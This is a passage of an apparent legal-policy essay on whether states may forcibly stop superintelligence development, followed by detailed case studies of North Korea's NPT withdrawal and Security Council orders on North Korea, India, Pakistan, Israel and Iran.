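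Supporters can reply that judges and diplomats developed these rules for armies and missiles, which give some warning. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, and it would be stronger if governments broadly agreed about the danger, but it does not show that the law has already changed. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that could start without either superpower, once its members had 20 percent of the world's population and economic output. Its members would recognize the most dangerous AI research as "tantamount to an armed attack". They could agree to that among themselves, but the United States and China, the most likely targets, would not have to accept it.

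The draft limits the use of force. Members must keep it proportionate, avoid civilian harm where practical and publish their reasons. They may not use it to seize territory or change a government, and must stop when the threat has gone. But the executive council reviews each action and decides by consensus. If the United States carried out a strike, the council could not find it unjustified without US agreement.

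Scher and colleagues also cite cases in which states acted against dangerous weapons programs, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes take such action, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it.

### Why outsiders might join, or be deterred

MIRI expects nearly every country to join in the end, mainly out of fear. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, argues that governments would have no incentive to race once they understood that superintelligence would kill them too. In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI compares the agreement to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, rivals who cooperated against a common enemy. MIRI admits that some powerful actors would still believe they could win the race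 and could not be deterred, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

Members, unlike outsiders, could own AI chips under supervision and use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poor members could get help with the cost of monitoring. The two founders, which are the main trading partners of many countries, could also threaten sanctions.

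Trade rules like these have helped a treaty before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with non-parties, and every UN member has now joined. But a banned chemical is easier to identify than a banned AI system. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that verifying compliance with an AI treaty would be hard, particularly telling benign AI from dangerous AI.

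The incentives work best on countries that want AI mainly for ordinary economic purposes. A government that thinks superintelligence would make it dominant will not give it up for access to supervised chips. Sanctions may not stop such a government either. MIRI's November post cites North Korea, along with Iran, as a good example of how the world can treat a country that seeks dangerous technology, because most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on it. But in their notes on Article XV, Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not stop North Korea's nuclear program.

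That leaves the threat of force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states can already disable one another's AI projects through hacking, corrupt insiders or, at worst, missiles. Above-ground data centers cannot currently withstand a hypersonic missile, and burying them would raise a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, expresses less confidence that this would deter anyone. Security at an AI project would have to be good enough to keep out thieves but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. Governments might also fail to prepare in time, or their leaders might not dare to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, suggests that a rival would probably notice a project that took months or years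 to reach superintelligence, but might miss a sudden breakthrough in algorithms.

Deterrence also depends on whether the target has nuclear weapons. Iraq and Iran had none when other countries bombed their nuclear facilities. A coalition would be far more reluctant to bomb a data center in Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which are all nuclear-armed. If one of them refused to join, the coalition would have to rely mostly on withholding chips, and would need to do so before that country had collected enough of them.

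## Whether leaving frees a state: North Korea and the NPT

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The withdrawal probably ended its duties under the treaty, by April 2003 at the latest. But in October 2006 the Security Council ordered North Korea to follow the treaty's terms anyway, imposing much the same duties under the UN Charter, so even a valid withdrawal did not leave it legally free to build nuclear weapons after that date. North Korea has ignored these duties, and current estimates of its arsenal run from 57 to 120 warheads.

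### The first notice, 1993

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. According to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the Soviet Union had reportedly made joining a condition for selling it power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years, until April 1992. By then it had been running a reactor of its own design at Yongbyon since 1986 and was building a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

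Inspectors arrived in May 1992 to check North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the declared plutonium and waste did not match the agency's own analysis, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The safeguards agreement also allowed special inspections, a power the agency had not used in North Korea before. In February 1993 the agency's director general demanded one, and North Korea refused again.

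On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and the demand for special inspections, which it said rested on fabricated American intelligence. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, twenty days after the notice, and referred the case to the Security Council. A withdrawal rule limited to states that the IAEA has already found in violation, such as Goldschmidt's narrower proposal, would therefore not have covered this withdrawal notice.

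The Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, but did not cite Chapter VII. Bunn and Rhinelander report that the other four permanent members and a majority of the elected members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. China and Pakistan abstained even on the milder text.

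In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal, one day before the three-month notice period ended. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang, which Bunn and Rhinelander credit for the suspension, took place a year later, in the next stage of the crisis.

### The second announcement, 2003

North Korea stayed in the NPT but limited inspectors' work. In May 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor's fuel so hastily that the IAEA could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. On 13 June it left the IAEA. The agency replied that this did not affect the safeguards agreement, which depended on membership in the NPT. The United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the plutonium plant when Carter found that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to negotiate.

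The result was the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, a consortium led by the United States would build North Korea two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material and supply fuel oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and verified the freeze for eight years, but they could never verify North Korea's original declaration.

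In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, which would have given it a second route to a bomb. North Korea later denied this. The consortium suspended the fuel oil shipments, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze. On 22 December it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

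On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It reasoned that it had used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

The IAEA's Board referred the matter to the Security Council again on 12 February. Council members discussed it on 9 April and expressed "concern". China insisted on negotiations. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it blocked even an order that North Korea keep complying with the treaty while the Council considered the North's reasons for leaving. China then hosted talks that eventually included both Koreas, Japan, Russia and the United States.

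North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. That September it promised in the six-party talks to abandon them and return to the NPT, but the deal soon stalled. In July 2006, after North Korea launched a series of missiles, the Council adopted Resolution 1695, its first on the country since 1993. The resolution strongly urged North Korea to return to the treaty but did not find a threat to the peace. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

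### Did the withdrawal take effect?

North Korea's count of the notice period is the weakest part of its legal case. Neither Article X nor Article 68 of the Vienna Convention mentions suspending a notice, though Article 68 lets a state revoke one before it takes effect. North Korea could argue that it had reserved its position, since it declared in 1993 that it was suspending the withdrawal only for as long as it considered necessary. But if a suspended notice can resume at any time, every party could give notice once, suspend it on the last day, and could then leave on one day's notice at any time. The Council would lose the three months that Article X gives it to act.

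The January announcement therefore probably started a new three-month period. NYCLA points out that this would only have delayed the withdrawal, because North Korea's obligations would still have ended three months after the 2003 notice. The latest possible withdrawal date is thus 10 April 2003. If North Korea left then, it was still a party when the IAEA's Board referred it to the Council, and Council members held their inconclusive discussion the day before it left.

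North Korea gave poor reasons for leaving. A military exercise might count as an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject if it really threatened nuclear attack, but a request to inspect waste sites is part of the treaty's own verification system. Bunn and Rhinelander think North Korea felt no need to give reasons in its 2003 announcement, while NYCLA records that it cited its 1993 notice and American failures under the Agreed Framework.

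Still, a poor reason does not make a withdrawal void. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, also hold that only good faith limits the departing state's judgment. There was evidence of bad faith. When North Korea restarted its facilities in December 2002, it denied planning a weapons program, and little more than two years later it announced that it had weapons. But the treaty gave no body the power to rule that North Korea had acted in bad faith.

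North Korea relied on Article X of the NPT, which contains no condition barring a state from withdrawing while it is breaking the treaty. Germany's 2004 proposal to add such a condition suggests that others also read the article this way. By contrast, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers another kind of exit, bars a state from relying on a fundamental change of circumstances that its own breach has caused.

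NYCLA offers North Korea an alternative defense, that it could suspend its own duties because other parties had broken the treaty first by failing to disarm and by sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. Even if those were material breaches, the Vienna Convention normally lets an injured state suspend a treaty only toward the state that broke it. North Korea would still have owed it to Japan, for example, not to build nuclear weapons.

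These arguments suggest that North Korea validly left the NPT in April 2003, which would mean that its safeguards agreement lapsed the same day. An older agreement from 1977 may have come back into force, but it covered only a Soviet-supplied research reactor and one small test facility, not the reactor that had produced the plutonium.

### Why its status remains undecided

Neither the parties to the NPT, nor the treaty's three depositary governments (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), nor the Security Council has issued an agreed statement on North Korea's withdrawal, according to the IAEA's fact sheet. The IAEA considers that it cannot decide the matter because it is not a party to the treaty. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) reports that UN documents have kept North Korea on the list of parties with a note that its status is uncertain.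 Accounts that say the UN rejects the withdrawal therefore go too far. The Arms Control Association's remark that the parties do not recognize the exit as valid is correct only in the sense that they have never agreed that it is valid.

The UN's usual figure also does not settle whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. Kim (2026), in *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, cites the UN as stating that 191 countries have joined the treaty, which would be true even if one had since left.

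North Korea did not attend the 2005 review conference, the first after it announced its withdrawal. The chair kept North Korea's nameplate to one side, a practice Ford calls a "charade", to avoid either implying that the country was still a party or accepting that it had left.

The parties had practical reasons not to recognize North Korea's withdrawal. The International Peace Institute explains that having no official withdrawal on record for others to copy would be convenient if North Korea ever came back. Recognizing the exit would also force the parties to respond. Doing nothing would suggest that a state may prepare for a weapons program inside the treaty and then leave, but a penalty would lack a clear legal basis if North Korea had merely used its Article X right to withdraw. The parties would also have to acknowledge a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised not to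 arm and then left the treaty.

The lack of a legal basis is a problem for the NPT's parties but not for the Security Council, which can act without a breach of the treaty. The ambiguity has also been harmful because it let North Korea ask for concessions in return for returning to the NPT. In September 2005, it offered to return in exchange for security assurances and a discussion about new reactors. If the parties had firmly treated it as a member all along, it would have been offering something it already owed, although inspectors would still not have gained access to its plants.

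### What resolution 1718 ordered

The Council adopted resolution 1718 unanimously on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's nuclear test. It found a threat to international peace and security and acted under Chapter VII. It limited itself to measures under Article 41 so that nobody could read the resolution as permission to use force. Three of the resolution's paragraphs deal with the NPT.

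In paragraph 3 the Council demanded that North Korea "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal". Paulus and Müller consider two readings. The Council might have regarded the withdrawal as void and wanted North Korea to admit it, or it might have accepted that North Korea had left the treaty and wanted it back. They prefer the second reading because in paragraph 4 the Council demanded that North Korea "return" to the treaty and to safeguards, and a state can only return to a treaty it has left. The wording is loose enough that governments with either view could have voted for it.

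Paragraph 6 avoids the problem. The Council "decides" that North Korea shall abandon all its nuclear weapons and nuclear programs completely, verifiably and irreversibly. North Korea must also strictly observe the duties of an NPT party and the terms of its 1992 safeguards agreement. It must go beyond that agreement by giving inspectors whatever access to people, documents, equipment and facilities the IAEA considers necessary.

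The Council incorporated the NPT's terms into its own order by reference. This did not make North Korea a party to the treaty, which only North Korea could do. A court could similarly order a former member of a gun club to keep storing weapons by the club's rules. The order would not restore the membership, and the former member could not end the order by resigning again. The duty in paragraph 6 comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, which has bound North Korea since it joined the UN in September 1991.

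The Security Council's order is stricter than the treaty. An NPT party can leave on three months' notice, but North Korea, as Paulus and Müller put it, "cannot lawfully escape the binding effect of a Chapter VII resolution". Only the Council can lift the duty, and any permanent member can veto that. The order also makes the dispute over the withdrawal much less important, because North Korea has had the same duties under the order since October 2006, even if its withdrawal from the treaty was valid.

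The dispute still matters for the period before that. If the exit was valid, no treaty or Council order clearly prohibited North Korea from building nuclear weapons for three and a half years, which was long enough for it to make plutonium and test a device. NYCLA concludes that the first test broke no international legal obligation. That may be too generous, because in 1992 North Korea had agreed with South Korea not to test nuclear weapons, though it is not certain that this promise was legally binding. NYCLA excuses North Korea from the promise by accepting its allegation that the United States was stockpiling nuclear weapons in the South, but according to Ford the Americans had removed them in the early 1990s. North Korea's second test, in May 2009, was clearly illegal because resolution 1718 was by then in force.

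After the second test the Council adopted resolution 1874, which repeated all three provisions. Joyner (2009), in *Introductory Note to the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1874*, knew of no other case in which the Council had asked a state to rejoin a treaty it had "duly withdrawn" from. He thinks this arguably challenges the core of state sovereignty and of the idea that international law rests on consent. He also finds it inconsistent for the Council to deny one state, perhaps forever, weapons that at least eight others have, including the Council's five permanent members.

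The objection has some force against paragraph 4, since joining a treaty is normally a free choice. Paulus and Müller reply that a demand to join violates none of the UN's purposes and principles, and that North Korea freely accepted the Charter, which gives the Council binding powers. The objection is weaker against paragraph 6, because the Council had already ordered Iraq to give up particular weapons in 1991, although it phrased that order as something Iraq must "accept". The inconsistency makes the order unfair but does not invalidate it.

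Resolution 1718 also falls outside the dispute over whether the Council may legislate, because it concerns one state and one crisis. For the same reason, it is not a precedent for binding every holdout state in advance.

### What North Korea did

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, and the Council answered each test with a unanimous Chapter VII resolution.

| Test | Resolution | Main additions |
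| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 (October 2006) | Order to disarm; bans on trade in major arms and weapons technology, and on luxury imports |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 (June 2009) | Wider arms embargo; appeal to inspect suspicious cargo; panel of experts |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 (March 2013) | Duty to inspect suspicious cargo and block financial services for weapons programs |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 (March 2016) | Duty to inspect all cargo; limits on mineral exports |
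| 9 September 2016 | 2321 (November 2016) | Cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 (September 2017) | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports |

The Council became steadily stricter with other states. In 2009 it only called upon them to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo, but by 2016 it required them to inspect all North Korean cargo. Tightening these demands was easier than changing North Korea's behavior, because most governments could comply without giving up much.

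IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 and confirmed that North Korea had shut down five facilities there and at a nearby site. They came under a deal from the six-party talks, on terms North Korea had negotiated, without the sweeping access the Security Council had ordered nine months earlier. In September 2008, North Korea had the inspectors remove the seals from its plutonium plant. In April 2009, after the Council's president condemned a rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation. The inspectors left on 16 April and have not returned.

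The Council's unity ended after 2017. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to impose further sanctions over missile launches. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that resolution 1874 had created to investigate violations, while thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia was by then using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, and the panel had begun to examine their use.

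Russia could end the panel with a single veto because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. The sanctions and the order to disarm have no expiry date, so they remain in force unless the Council repeals them. Russia had wanted the sanctions to require annual renewal as well, which would have let it end them by veto too. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

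Estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to Metro Seoul's *North Korea's Warheads Up by 10 in a Year to an Estimated 60* (2026). CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that President Trump gave a figure of 57 in August, and that South Korea's defense minister told lawmakers the next day that the number was generally thought to be between 80 and 120. Even by the lowest estimate, North Korea has a large program, which the Council has prohibited for twenty years.

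North Korea now bases its legal position on its own law. During the NPT review conference in May 2026, its UN ambassador, Kim Song, cited the country's constitution and its law on nuclear forces, and declared that North Korea "is not bound by the NPT in any case". IANS's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure* (2026) quotes him as calling any attempt to enforce the treaty's obligations on the country a "wanton violation" of the treaty's spirit.

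Kim Song is probably right about the treaty, but resolution 1718 requires the same conduct from North Korea as a UN member. Its constitution does not excuse it, because a state may not use domestic law to justify breaching a treaty, and the Charter is a treaty that North Korea accepted to gain its seat in the General Assembly. In September 2026 a vice foreign minister nevertheless told the Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally", as reported in The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

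China's position may be shifting. Kim Jong Un and Xi Jinping held a summit around the start of December 2026, and neither publicly mentioned denuclearization. When Kim Bo-kyoung of The Korea Times then asked the Chinese embassy in Seoul whether China now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, the embassy pointed to its ambassador's statement on 26 November that China's support for the NPT was unchanged. That statement came before the summit, so it is weak evidence of China's position since. Even if China did recognize North Korea as a nuclear power, the Council's order would stand, because the United States, Britain and France could each veto its repeal.

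### What the four views can claim

Supporters of Council compulsion can argue that it succeeded legally. The Council imposed a ban and an inspection system on a state that had left the treaty containing them, and few lawyers doubt that it had that power. They can also argue that the Council did not try compulsion when it was most likely to work. In 1993 and early 2003, before North Korea had tested a weapon, the Council issued only appeals. But China resisted, and any permanent member can do the same for a state it wants to protect, so delay is a normal risk of relying on the Council.

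The evidence on how states have behaved favors defenders of free consent. IAEA inspectors confirmed a shutdown at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002 and again from 2007 to 2008, both times after a negotiated deal. The NPT's inspectors had also found signs of undeclared plutonium within nine months of arriving. No other state has left the treaty since, although Ford notes that Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia have threatened to. But North Korea's consent lasted only while it thought it was getting enough in return. Both deals collapsed, and American officials believe that it was working on uranium enrichment during part of the first.

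Supporters of backing a treaty with Council decisions can point out that resolution 1718 imposed a whole inspection system in one paragraph, because the NPT and the 1992 safeguards agreement already contained the details. They can also argue that a resolution adopted in advance would have applied in January 2003 without a new vote, so China could not have delayed the obligation for three and a half years. But such a resolution could not by itself have put inspectors back into Yongbyon. North Korea has refused a direct order since 2006, and an earlier one would have worked only if the Council had also been willing to enforce it while North Korea was weaker.

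The North Korean case gives the coalition view mixed support. North Korea's reactor depended little on imports, so exporters had little to withhold. The effect of threatening force is harder to judge. The United States was preparing to strike in June 1994, shortly before North Korea agreed to the freeze, and the threat may have helped. But the offer of reactors and oil may have mattered more, and North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul made any attack very risky. The monitoring team formed in 2024 shows that a coalition can take over some of the Council's work after a veto, though the team can only publish evidence of violations and cannot make Russia or China act on it.

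North Korea is also an unusual country. It borders two permanent members of the Council, its government can survive isolation that would bring down most others, and it could threaten a neighbor's capital before it had nuclear weapons. Its defiance is strong evidence that a Council order may fail, but much weaker evidence about how a state that depends on foreign trade, or has no protector on the Council, would respond to the same order. Nobody knows, either, how many warheads North Korea would have built without sanctions.

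The case also does not show that a treaty without an exit clause would have kept North Korea to its obligations. According to the IAEA's analysis, North Korea was already hiding plutonium from inspectors before it gave notice of withdrawal in 1993. Without a right to leave, it might have stayed in the treaty and continued cheating. Inspectors would have kept their legal right of access, but North Korea had refused them access while it was a member.

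## What Council orders achieved with India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran

The Security Council has never given India, Pakistan or Israel a clearly binding order like the one North Korea ignored. It has asked all three to join the NPT or accept inspections, and none has joined. India put more of its reactors under inspection after 2008, but it did so in return for nuclear trade. Iran, which is still a party to the NPT, received binding orders from 2006 but kept enriching uranium for seven years before accepting limits in a negotiated deal.

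### Israel and resolution 487

When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor on 7 June 1981, Iraq belonged to the NPT and the IAEA was satisfied with its safeguards there. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns" the attack, "calls upon" Israel to refrain from further such attacks, and in paragraph 5 "calls upon Israel urgently" to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The preamble notes that Israel has not joined the NPT, but the resolution does not call on it to join.

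Under the Namibia test, this was almost certainly an appeal. The Council did not cite Chapter VII or find a threat to the peace under Article 39. American and Iraqi diplomats had agreed on the wording, and the United States accepted it because it contained no sanctions. Some governments still thought Israel should do more than consider the appeal. In *Resolution 41/12* of 1986, the UN General Assembly expressed deep concern at Israel's "refusal to comply", but the Assembly cannot make a Council appeal binding.

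Israel followed neither request. It has never let IAEA inspectors into the Dimona reactor, the presumed source of plutonium for an arsenal that SIPRI put at about 90 warheads in January 2025. It bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 and Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

### India, Pakistan and resolution 1172

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. The Council responded on 6 June with the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998)*, again unanimously. The verbs get weaker as the requests get larger:

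| Paragraph | Verb | Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | "Demands" | No further nuclear tests |
| 7 | "Calls upon" | Stop weapons programs, missile development and production of bomb material |
| 8 | "Encourages" | Other states to block exports that could assist those programs |
| 13 | "Urges" | Join the NPT and the test ban treaty "without delay and without conditions" |

The Council also recalled that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so joining would have meant disarming. It did not cite Chapter VII. In the preamble it recalled a 1992 statement that proliferation threatens international peace, but it made no new finding about South Asia. In paragraph 16 it said only that it was ready to consider how to ensure implementation.

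A lawyer could argue that paragraph 3 was binding, since "demands" is a strong verb and the International Court of Justice does not require a reference to Chapter VII. That argument fails for paragraph 13, because "urges" does not express an order. Pakistan was unmoved, whether or not the text was binding. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), it told the Council that it had been left with no choice but to exercise its nuclear option.

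Neither India nor Pakistan has announced a test since. Ending tests is the only request that both have met, but the Council can take little credit for it. India had already declared a moratorium in May, before the resolution, and Pakistan declared its own a few days after it. American law had also imposed sanctions on both countries as soon as they tested. They did the opposite of everything else the Council asked. SIPRI estimates that India had about 180 warheads in January 2025 and Pakistan about 170.

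The permanent members did not press India and Pakistan to comply. Fifteen days after voting for the resolution, Russia signed an agreement to build two power reactors in India. The United States lifted most of its own sanctions in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. After the Council repeated its call to join the NPT in resolution 1887, India replied that there was no question of its joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

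### Inspections by separate agreement

India, Pakistan and Israel admit IAEA inspectors to some sites, usually because a foreign supplier made inspections a condition of sale. The buyer and the agency sign an agreement that lists the reactor, its fuel and other supplied items. Inspectors then check that nobody uses those items, or the plutonium made with them, for weapons.

In Israel, inspections cover a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq. Pakistan accepts inspections at its power reactors, which came from Canada and China, but not at the Kahuta enrichment plant or the Khushab reactors, which make plutonium for its weapons. Before 2008, India had four power reactors under safeguards, two built with American help and two with Canadian, and was due to add the two from Russia.

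Inspectors can verify much less under these agreements than under NPT safeguards. At an Indian power reactor, they can establish only that the reactor is not feeding India's weapons program, which is known to exist elsewhere. But the governments that signed these agreements never joined the NPT, so they cannot end them by withdrawing from it.

### The suppliers' exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade between their countries. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group barred this because India did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India therefore offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, operating or under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. It also promised to keep its moratorium on tests, give inspectors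 somewhat wider access, tighten its export controls and not spread enrichment technology.

The group, which then had 45 members, decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way on 6 September 2008 after heavy American pressure and a public Indian statement reaffirming the moratorium. India did not have to give up any weapons or join the NPT.

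Supporters, including the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that inspecting more of India's program was better than waiting for a disarmament that would never come. Six of the 14 reactors the deal covered were already under safeguards or due to be, so it added eight. Another eight stayed outside safeguards. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs.

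The exemption also damaged the bargain behind the NPT. Brazil, South Africa and many others had given up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities, partly to get access to this trade. India got the access and kept its weapons. Pakistan asked for the same terms and was refused, though China kept selling it reactors, claiming that an older contract allowed the sales.

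In 1998 the five permanent members urged India to join the NPT without conditions. In 2008, as members of the suppliers' group, all five agreed to trade with India outside the treaty. This did not legally contradict the 1998 resolution, which had only discouraged exports that could assist weapons programs. But a government considering whether to stay outside the NPT could reasonably conclude that the Council's disapproval would fade, at least if the country was large enough and the United States wanted it as a partner.

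### Iran under Council orders, 2006 to 2015

Iran differs because it joined the NPT and never left. In 2002 an exile group exposed an enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 and reported it to the Council the next year. The Council then adopted six resolutions.

| Resolution | Vote | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14 to 1 | Demand under Article 40 that Iran suspend enrichment |
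| 1737 (December 2006) | 15 to 0 | Order under Article 41 to suspend; ban on sensitive nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; a sanctions committee |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 15 to 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 14 to 0, one abstention | Travel bans; wider limits on sensitive goods |
| 1835 (September 2008) | 15 to 0 | Earlier orders reaffirmed, with no new sanctions |
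| 1929 (June 2010) | 12 to 2, one abstention | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on work on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads |

The orders went further than the NPT, which does not prohibit enrichment. Loiselle notes Iran's argument that Article IV of the treaty gave it the right to enrich for peaceful purposes. Charter obligations prevail over other agreements, so the argument did not help Iran legally, but it helped a good deal politically because many developing countries wanted to protect the same right.

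Russia and China weakened several of the drafts but voted for all six resolutions. Iran nevertheless went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. It accepted temporary limits only in November 2013, and in July 2015 it concluded a full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the five permanent members and Germany. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and gave inspectors wider access. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits.

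The Council's orders alone do not explain the deal. They required Iran to stop enriching uranium, but the deal let it continue at a low level. By 2013 Iran also had a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending its isolation. The most damaging sanctions came from the United States and the European Union, which targeted Iran's oil exports and banks in 2012. Biersteker and Hudáková (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, describe the UN's measures on Iran as narrow by comparison.

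The Council also contributed indirectly. Its resolutions asked states to "exercise vigilance" in dealings with Iran, and many governments took this request, made under a binding Chapter VII mandate, as encouragement to impose harsher measures of their own. Without the six resolutions, European governments would probably have found it harder to justify an oil embargo. Negotiators could then offer to suspend sanctions.

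### The return of sanctions in 2025

In resolution 2231 (2015) the Council endorsed the deal and provided for the end of its six earlier resolutions. Under a procedure known as snapback, a state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The old resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they normally could, because Iran needed the new resolution to pass.

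The United States left the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and restored its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, weeks before the option was due to expire.

On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which also failed, by four votes to nine, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025) lists the measures due to return, which included the arms embargo, the missile restrictions,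 asset freezes, travel bans and the ban on enrichment.

China and Russia deny that any of this had legal effect. They called the European notice "null and void" because, in their view, the three countries had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure (Security Council Report, 2025). The first two points have some support in the Namibia opinion, in which the International Court of Justice stated that a party that fails to fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship.

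The Europeans still have the better case. Resolution 2231 based snapback on a participant's belief about Iran's performance and set no condition on the participant's own record. The three countries had never left the deal, had opened its dispute procedure in January 2020, and were plainly right that Iran had exceeded the limits. But no court is likely to rule on the question, so each side acts on its own reading of the resolution.

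In their *Letter dated 30 October 2025*, China, Iran and Russia told the head of the IAEA that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October and that his mandate to report under it had ended. When the Council met on the subject in 2026, Russia objected to holding the meeting. Britain answered that all six resolutions had been back in force since 28 September 2025, according to a United Nations transcript.

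Snapback is the closest thing in practice to the standing resolution that Pierre Goldschmidt proposed for the NPT. It got around the veto, since sanctions returned over the objections of two permanent members, but it did not make those members carry out the sanctions. Iran responded by suspending an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA earlier the same month.

### Threats to leave

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT after almost every setback since June 2025. When Israel attacked Iran that month, members of parliament began preparing a bill to leave the treaty, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. A day after the law took effect in July, the foreign minister said Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement (*Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says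 foreign minister*, The Irish Times, 2025).

After UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, another bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was drafted. Ghana News Agency's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025) reported that the draft was not yet on parliament's agenda and would need the approval of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In November 2025, after the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution against Iran, a member of parliament told Iran International that withdrawal was one of the options under review.

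The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 produced Iran's most detailed withdrawal bill so far. According to Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, the bill would take Iran out of the NPT, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal, and seek new nuclear agreements with friendly countries. Its sponsor introduced it on 28 March for consideration with "triple urgency", but parliament had not met in person since the war began. The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could also veto it. Meanwhile, Iran submitted five working papers to the NPT review conference, which would be unusual for a country about to leave the treaty.

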